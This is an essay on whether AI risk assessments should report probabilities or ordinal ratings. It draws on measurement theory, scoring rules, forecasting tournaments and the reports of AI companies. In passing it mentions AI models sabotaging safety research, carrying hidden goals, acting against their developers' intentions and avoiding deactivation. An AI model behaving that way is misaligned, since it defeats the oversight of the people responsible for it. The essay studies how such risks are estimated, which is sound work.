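# When AI Risk Assessments Should Report Probabilities and When They Should Report Ratings

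## Probabilities, ratings and what each allows a reader to do

A risk assessment is a judgement about what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish such assessments for catastrophes that have never happened, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research, and they mostly give the results in words. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the AI company Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary table gave no probabilities. Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that its AI development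 and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

Suppose a board member who has read that table must decide whether to buy one more safeguard. It costs $10 million and would remove the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe. The answer depends on how probable the catastrophe is, and "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for a defined event over a defined period, and it obeys the rules of probability. An ordinal rating is a label or score that shows which of two things ranks higher, but not by how much. The two differ in what a reader can legitimately do with them. Either can be written in numerals or words, so a score of "3 out of 5" is still a rating and "one in a thousand" is still a probability.

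### Four kinds of scale

The vocabulary comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers on a scale without losing the information they record.

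| Scale | What it establishes | Rewriting that leaves it intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
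| Ratio | Also equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

Inches and centimetres record length equally well, so a conclusion about length should be the same in both. In *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the statistician David Hand gave this as Stevens' reasoning for using only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate rewriting of the measurements.

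An ordinal rating can legitimately be rewritten in very many ways. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) states that a rewriting f of a score s is permissible when it preserves order, so that s(i) > s(j) holds exactly when f(s(i)) > f(s(j)). Squaring a set of positive scores meets this condition, and so does making one gap between scores a thousand times larger while leaving the other gaps unchanged.

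Sums, averages and products of ratings can rank models differently depending on which numbers stand for the labels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several number codes for the five labels from "very low" to "very high", including a plain code (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and a doubling code (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). Suppose Model A is rated "very low" on one hazard and "high" on another, while Model B is rated "medium" on both. Under the plain code, A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B looks worse. Under the doubling code, A averages 4.5 and B averages 4, so A looks worse. Sums reverse in the same way. Products can reverse too. "Very low" times "very high" is less than "low" times "medium" under the plain code (5 against 6) but greater under the doubling code (16 against 8). Both codes keep the labels in order, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either result. Risk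 matrices, the grids that combine a rating of likelihood with a rating of impact, routinely have this problem. The median avoids it, because the middle rating stays in the middle under any code that keeps the labels in order.

Statisticians never accepted Stevens' rule as a blanket ban. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson argued that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. In one of their examples, the organisers of a reception handed out raffle tickets numbered from 1 as people arrived, and the winning ticket was 126. A guest first used that number only as a label, to check for a prize. The guest then looked round the room and remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in it, correctly treating the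 number as a count.

The raffle argument seems right, and it also shows when a reader could calculate with a risk rating. The guest could calculate with her ticket because she knew how the organisers had handed tickets out. If a company states beforehand that "very low" means below 1 in 10,000 per year, the label becomes part of an anchored scale, a set of words or levels that each have a stated range of probability, and a reader can calculate with that range. Without such a statement, nobody outside the company knows even roughly how far apart the levels are, and the objection to Stevens doesn't justify averaging them.

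Krisper classes probabilities as a ratio scale, like distances and weights, so 0.2% is twice 0.1%. Unlike weights, though, probabilities have a fixed upper limit, since they run from 0 for impossibility to 1 for certainty. One may write 0.001 as 0.1%, but doubling every probability on a list would turn 60% into 120%. Velleman and Wilkinson pointed out that percentages with both a floor and a ceiling fit none of Stevens' scale types comfortably.

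### What a probability has to specify

To interpret "40%" as a probability, a reader needs to know which event it refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could refer to two different events. It may mean that rain falls at some time on 40% of days like this one, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain.

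The same problem affects AI systems. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that one interaction with a system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, independently of the rest, there is a 63% chance that a million interactions will cause at least one harm. Both figures describe the same system, and a company that wants a light regulatory burden will prefer to quote the smaller one. Gasiola and colleagues call such choices "risk hacking" and advise regulators to require estimates under several interpretations.

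A probability needs an event, a system or population in which the event could happen, a period, and a statement of the information behind it. People forget the last of these most often. Astronomers supplied all four for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), in *2024 YR4*, recorded that in late January 2025 the probability of the asteroid hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 rose above 1%, the network's threshold for issuing a notification. Discover Magazine's *Chances of City-Killer Asteroid Impacting the Moon Raised* reported that the probability peaked at 3.1% in February. EarthSky reported that further observations then lowered it to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

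A collision with the Moon on the same date still looked possible, and astronomers raised its probability to 4.3%. NASA (2026) ruled it out in March 2026, using observations the James Webb Space Telescope had made in February. NASA attributed the revision to more precise knowledge of where the asteroid would be; its course had not changed. The earlier 4.3% was the right figure for what astronomers knew at the time. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines a subjective probability in much the same way, as a statement of an assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available. It is harder to say whether anyone can test such a probability when the event has no precedent.

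### What a reader can do with the number

With a probability in hand, the board member can compare the risk with the stakes. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. In symbols, following Gasiola and colleagues, it is the sum of P(E) × s(E) over events E, where s is severity. The safeguard pays for itself if

p × $10 billion > $10 million, that is, if p > 0.001, or 0.1%.

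At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $100 million, ten times the price of the safeguard. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100,000, and the safeguard costs a hundred times what it saves. A rating of "very low" could describe either case, a problem called range compression, in which very different risks get the same label. The board member does not need a precise estimate, only to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point of 0.1%. A company that wrote "below 1 in 10,000" would have given her enough information to decide on the purchase. If the safeguard removed only half the risk, the break-even point would be 0.2%.

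Some people don't decide by expected harm alone. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rule can classify an extremely severe but very improbable harm as a minimal risk. They note that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bans certain practices regardless of how likely the harm is. Someone who would pay extra to avoid ruin will buy the safeguard at a probability somewhat below 0.1%, but still needs a probability to compare with that lower threshold. Only someone prepared to forbid the activity outright can decide without one.

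A reader can also calculate how probabilities accumulate. Suppose each release of a new model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, independently of every other release. The chance of getting through 50 releases without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 0.951, which leaves about a 5% chance of at least one. If the chance per release is 1%, the same calculation gives about 39%. An assessor might well rate the risk of each release "very low" in both cases, but hardly anyone would describe a 39% chance that way.

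The total risk depends heavily on whether the releases are independent. If all 50 models share one hidden flaw that either causes a catastrophe at the first release or never does, the total for the milder series is still 0.1%, the same as for a single release. However the releases depend on one another, coherence (the requirement that a set of probabilities obey the rules of probability) means the total cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5% in the milder series and 50% in the other. A reader cannot calculate such a limit from 50 ratings of "very low".

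A reader can also update a probability on new evidence. Suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous hidden goal is 0.1%, and a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the goal exists as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. A reader who starts with the rating "very low" can conclude that the risk has risen, but not whether it has risen enough to change the rating. Anthropic judged the overall risk from its model Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This ranks the models within a single rating, and is consistent with either a 10% increase in risk or a hundredfold one.

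People can score probabilities against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Single forecasts can be scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects to predictions built on words such as "significantly" because they are much harder to falsify and so do less to improve the assessor's model. Its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), adds that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, even before the outcome is known. Two reviewers who both approve a rating of "low" may never discover that one puts the probability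 at 0.01% and the other at 3%.

### What ratings do well

Many decisions need only a ranking. A team with time to examine three hazards out of twenty needs to know which three rank highest, but not by how much. Gasiola and colleagues describe a form of triage they call "severity-first", in which a regulator ranks AI systems by how bad their harms would be and then spends money on estimating probabilities only for those above a cut-off. This is a sensible use of a rating because good estimates are expensive.

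Sometimes the evidence supports only a ranking. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a court that must choose between a person's data protection and a company's freedom to do business, and finds for the person. The court has ranked the two interests without assigning a numerical value to either. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that one model completes more steps of a dangerous task than another has a reason to rank the first as more worrying, but very little evidence of how often anyone will seriously attempt the task. Converting that ranking directly into "a 2% risk" would present a rating as a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that specific guidance on presenting risk estimates for advanced AI is lacking, and warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

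Ratings also work well as triggers for set responses. The AI Act prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on high-risk ones and leaves minimal-risk ones alone, so a company can tell its duties from its system's category. Whoever sets these responses has to weigh the burden of each one against the harms. If either changes later, readers can't tell from the category alone whether the response still makes sense.

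Assessors can report both a probability and a rating. Astronomers place asteroids on the Torino Scale, whose levels combine the probability of an impact with its consequences. EarthSky reported that the asteroid 2024 YR4 fell on 20 February 2025 from level 3, "Meriting Attention by Astronomers", to level 1, "Normal". The impact probability was also public throughout, so people could use it for decisions that the levels did not fit.

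### Likelihood, confidence and severity

The Torino Scale deliberately combines two quantities. In ordinary talk about AI, people usually mix quantities by accident, and there are three to confuse. Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is how probable the outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence for the likelihood judgement is. Confidence can be high or low at any level of likelihood. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so "low risk" can describe a frequent nuisance or a remote disaster.

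Two probabilities can be equal even when we are more confident in one than the other. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, and another has either two heads or two tails, but its owner won't say which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, and a bettor should accept the same odds on either. But one toss of the second coin will move its probability of heads to 0 or 100%, while one more toss of the first will hardly change it. Confidence therefore matters when deciding whether to gather more evidence before acting.

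An assessor can show that the evidence is weak by giving a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* gives the example of an evaluator who replaces a 40% chance that a model produces inaccurate information with "between 25% and 50%". For the $10 million safeguard, a range from 0.2% to 2% is wide but still justifies buying, since all of it lies above the break-even point of 0.1%. A range from 0.01% to 1% extends to both sides of that point, so the next few dollars may be better spent on testing than on the safeguard.

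A reader cannot tell from a one-word rating whether a change reflects the size of the risk or the quality of the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, 2026) quoted more of the reasoning. Anthropic held that its arguments implied a very low risk, but wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low", because of increased uncertainty. The new rating could therefore reflect a greater danger, which would be a reason to buy safeguards, or poorer evidence about much the same danger, which would be a reason to run more tests.

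Outside reviewers can question the confidence placed in a risk estimate without disputing the estimated likelihood. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The risk may be that low, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

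## What makes a number a probability when the event has never happened

METR could fault Anthropic's evidence, but it had no past catastrophes to check the rating against. It would have faced the same difficulty if Anthropic had written "0.01%" instead of "very low". When an event has never happened, it is unclear what such a figure measures, or how its author could learn that it should have been ten times higher.

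### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On one view, called the frequency view, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it occurs over a long run of similar cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed the view in the early twentieth century, accepted that it leaves a single event with no probability. He held that an insurer could know what share of 40-year-old men would die within a year, but that "the probability of death" meant nothing for one particular man.

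Estimating a probability from past frequencies also requires choosing a set of similar cases, which statisticians call the reference class. The choice matters little for car insurance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for an insurer. For human extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A strict frequentist would go further and deny that "0.01%" is a probability here at all.

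The rival view treats a probability as a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1931 arrived at it independently. Ramsey was answering the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. He proposed measuring belief by betting. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences among uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she assigned probabilities to events and values to outcomes, then chose the option with the highest expected value.

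Even if a probability is only a belief, coherence rules some numbers out. The usual argument for coherence is that an assessor without it can be led into a sure loss. Suppose her degree of belief is 0.51 that a catastrophe will happen this decade and also 0.51 that it will not (the figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.02 to collect $1. If her numbers were 0.40 and 0.50, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and she would owe $1. She can avoid both losses only if her two numbers add up to 1.

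Philosophers disagree about how much this argument proves. Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces considerable confusion to that. Losing two cents seems more like a financial mistake than a mistake in reasoning, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on human extinction. Asking the assessor to choose between precautions avoids the second problem, because nothing has to be settled after the event. She can be asked whether she would rather remove this risk for a year or remove a known 1-in-1,000 chance of the same harm. If she finds it hard to choose, her probability is about 0.1%.

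De Finetti also explained why people who start with different beliefs often end up with similar ones. If they regard a series of trials as interchangeable, and nobody has ruled out any possibility in advance, their estimates will all approach the observed frequency given enough data. After only a few trials with no events, people mostly keep the opinions they started with.

### Why honest forecasts score best

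Coherence compares a forecaster's numbers with one another. Scoring compares them with what happened. The squared gap between probability and outcome is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected penalty is

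q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report can't change the last term, which depends only on what she believes. Reporting p = q makes the term before it zero, so honesty minimises her expected penalty.

The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, has the same property. Its penalty is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Many reasonable-looking rules lack the property, including the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. The table gives the expected penalties for someone who believes the probability is 10%.

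| Report | Squared gap (Brier) | Logarithmic | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | Infinite | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

If the penalty is the plain gap, she does best by reporting 0%, which she doesn't believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report is the single best one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that such rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty, since a forecaster who works out a better q can expect a lower penalty.

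All of this requires an outcome, and for rare events the outcomes are slow to tell forecasters apart. Suppose two assessors disagree about the chance that releasing a new model causes a catastrophe. One puts it at 0.1% and the other at 1%. A release without a catastrophe is slightly more probable on the lower figure, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1, the number of uneventful releases n must satisfy

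(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331.

Telling a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per release from a 1% risk would take about 330 uneventful releases, or more than 27 years at one release a month. A reader who began 20 to 1 in favour of 1% would still be undecided after that. A single catastrophe would count 10 to 1 in favour of 1% and cancel about 250 of the uneventful releases. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% would take about 3,300 releases. These figures assume that releases are independent and equally risky. Newer models are more capable than older ones, so telling the risks apart is probably harder than this.

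### Tests that do not wait for the catastrophe

Since no one can wait for 330 releases, forecasters have looked for indirect tests. The easiest is to ask for several related numbers and check whether they are consistent. In *The Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew points out that nobody should think a two-metre rise in sea level more likely than a one-metre rise, because the larger rise includes the smaller. Similarly, suppose an expert gives 80% to AI far surpassing humans this century and 20% to an existential catastrophe if it does. Those numbers imply at least a 16% chance of existential catastrophe overall, so if she also puts that chance at 5%, at least one of the three numbers has to change. This test exposes numbers that people wrote down without much thought, but it can't settle a disagreement between someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 20% if each is coherent.

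Forecasts of precursor events can give an estimate of catastrophe some factual basis. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones are neither unique nor rare and a good record on past ones is evidence about the next. The link between a precursor and the catastrophe is less well supported. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. At the start, the worried participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

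Both sides spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether the evaluators now called METR would find that AI systems could operate autonomously, for instance by avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A correct forecast of that milestone would show that someone understands AI progress, but it would do very little to settle which side was right about 2100.

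Conditional forecasts at least commit forecasters to how they will respond to new evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of the event at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. She says that her probability will fall to 6.2% if the development occurs and rise to 29.7% if it does not. These numbers are coherent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. In 2030 anyone can check whether she revises her probability as promised, and if she stays at 25%, she should explain why. This check does not test whether 6.2% was the right revision.

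Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for an estimate of what a policy would achieve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with COVID-19 mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths given a mandate even if she is sure that masks save lives. Likewise, a catastrophe may be more probable given that a company buys a safeguard, because companies buy them when they are frightened. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy were imposed immediately, with everything else initially unchanged.

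We might also trust a number because the person or method behind it has done well on questions whose outcomes are now known. Researchers can score the records of geopolitical forecasters, including intelligence analysts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such records carry over to events that have never happened. They would be no more inclined to expect aliens if someone with a good record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

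They also argue that forecasters' records can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks, which they call "simply empirically undetectable". In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under Brier's.

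That goes too far. In their example F and G answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the one question in a hundred with a true probability below 1%, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. An organiser who asked only about events that rare would need about a thousand. A long tournament could ask that many about, say, extreme weather and bank failures, and could expose G's habit in those fields, but the objection about elections and aliens would still apply to any conclusion about AI.

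### Scoring forecasters against one another

When no outcome is available, an organiser can reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to study the question and answer honestly, her best strategy is to do the same.

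Karger and colleagues show that forecasters rewarded for agreeing can do just as well without effort. In their example, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They win if all three do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million, but also if all three simply write zero. The lazy solution fails once the others know that one of the three always does the modelling. Karger and colleagues list other dangers, such as friends in different groups coordinating their answers, or a forecaster leaving out something true because she expects the other group not to know it.

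A study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, it asked 1,284 online participants to predict ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for bonuses under Brier scoring, which rewards accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that a random draw would decide the bonuses. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a measure that used each participant's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but still better than the control group.

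Reciprocal scoring can motivate honest effort nearly as well as scoring against real outcomes, at least when effort leads people towards the truth. A few hours of reading will improve anyone's forecast of the oil price but may do nothing for a forecast of extinction, and if all the forecasters share a mistake, they earn prizes by predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters can start from those. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that the gains in information may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would be worth having.

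Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) handles a shared mistake better. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If Americans are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many will say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg will say no and expect to be outnumbered, so "no", the correct answer, will get more votes than the group predicted. MIT News reported that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, on questions ranging from state capitals to skin diagnoses and art prices. But the method depends on some people knowing the answer and knowing that others don't, and it is hard to see who would have that knowledge about a catastrophe in 2100.

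### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

A reader cannot use any of these tests to determine whether 0.1% or 20% is nearer the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in three ways. She can generalise from past cases, which requires a reference class. She can calculate from a trusted model, as scientists do for giant asteroids. They estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and use nuclear test data to work out what size would darken the skies. If she can do neither, she can offer her own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call the result "feelings dressed up as numbers".

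Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely the judgements vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are biased upwards, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

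One of the paper's reasons for expecting exaggeration doesn't work. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong receives a penalty that no later score can offset. The paper argues that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will therefore rationally report its higher end. But as its footnote correctly states, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster considers 1% and one in a million equally good guesses, the mean is about 0.5%. That is far above the lower guess, but she should also use it to calculate expected harm.

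Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, though, is about legitimacy. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that in a liberal democracy it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. So the board member weighing a $10 million safeguard may use a personal probability, and an AI company cannot use their argument as a reason not to state one.

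However, governments that refuse to use numbers still have to judge likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good "even if the risk is negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. They are judging one probability to be higher than another, and they need grounds for that too. One reader commented beneath their essay that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. One answer, in their footnotes, is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks AI developers are imposing a danger on everyone else will put the burden on the developers. Better forecasts would not settle this dispute about who must prove what.

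Wide disagreement also matters less when every estimate supports the same decision. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, still more than 150 times apart. Yet a precaution justified at any probability above 0.1% would be worth taking on either figure. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even 0.12% may be a vast overestimate, and no existing test rules that out.

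The collaboration also shows what people can learn from stating numbers they cannot check. Its organisers could measure how much of the gap between the two groups each possible cause explained. Misunderstanding explained little, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about events before 2030 also explained little. The time horizon and the choice of outcome mattered a great deal. When both groups were asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included a collapse in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

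The remaining disagreement was mostly a difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the many species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived, and put more trust in arguments with many steps. A reader choosing between 0.12% and 20% is largely choosing between these starting points.

### The partly seen die

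An event that has never happened may call for a range of probabilities rather than a single number. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but have no basis for giving them probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, as if they thought fewer than 30 balls were black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought more than 30 were black. No single probability of black fits both choices. People know only that it lies between 0 and 2/3, and theories of imprecise probability use such ranges in place of single numbers.

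*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies a related theory to AI. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. In this theory, "belief" measures how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll. It is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. "Plausibility" measures how far the evidence allows for a star. It is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might have stars too. If you have to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

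Lohn records such a position as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the certainty that the event will happen, and plausibility is that certainty plus the ignorance. To calculate the probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the certainty that the event will happen by the sum of the two certainties, which for the die gives (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3.

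This distinguishes between views that give the same probability. The worried group's 25% could mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), a view with no ignorance and strong evidence that AI will be safe. It could also mean (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), where there is almost no evidence either way and a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible. In principle, the worried group and the sceptics could have the same evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

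The extra questions would help a reader see whether a rating of "very low" is based on evidence of safety or only on a lack of evidence of danger. But the numbers still depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The figure of 1/3 for the die comes from assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face is instead equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability is 5/12.

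Combining experts' judgments makes this worse. Lohn gives the example of two experts who say they are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to safety, one standard method of combination, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls the wide variation in results between methods "an important shortcoming" and accepts that eliciting these quantities is as hard as eliciting probabilities. Lohn writes that the aim is to think and communicate better about risk more than to measure it accurately.

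A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. If someone offers you a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a star comes up, a range from 1/6 to 4/6 permits you to buy or refuse. You need a further rule, such as assuming the worst. Someone who represents total ignorance by the full range from 0 to 1 can't learn from ordinary evidence, because no update moves either end. Intervals and belief functions are a more honest way to report thin evidence, but you still have to make the hard judgement of where the range begins and ends.

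*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI poses a deeper problem than Knight's, because nobody can even list the harms it might cause. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, in repeated rounds. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined disasters. In one exercise, it gave them the street corner, wind speed and quantity of radioactive caesium for a car bomb in Atlanta. More scenarios would cover more of the risk, but their total would leave out whatever nobody had imagined. An assessor can avoid needing a complete list by defining the event by its result, such as a million deaths in one year from the actions of AI systems, but she must then guess how much probability to add for routes she has not thought of.

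### Doubling, negating and combining

A personal probability for an unprecedented event may be coherent and honest but badly wrong. It is still a probability if the person who states it accepts its implications, which can be checked with three operations.

An assessor's number for an event that has never happened is a probability only if she accepts what follows from it. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 2% in its first year. She should be as willing to publish a 98% chance of no catastrophe. If new evidence doubled the figure to 4%, she should agree that the expected harm had doubled and that removing the risk was worth twice as much. She should also accept that ten such models, if their risks are independent, carry an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. If she objects that she "didn't mean it that way", the 2% was a rating written as a percentage. Someone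 who scores a risk 3 out of 5 would be right to object, because doubling or negating a score on that scale has no defined meaning.

Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. If doom means the death of everyone alive, 15% implies more than a billion expected deaths. Khan may have accepted that implication and still felt hopeful, in which case she was stating a probability. If she would have rejected it, her listeners could learn from the 15% only that she was less worried than other people.

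## Intelligence estimates and words of likelihood

Intelligence analysts also have to judge events that have never happened, and they usually report their judgements in words. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies assessed the chance of an invasion by the Soviet Union's satellite states and wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the sentence. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

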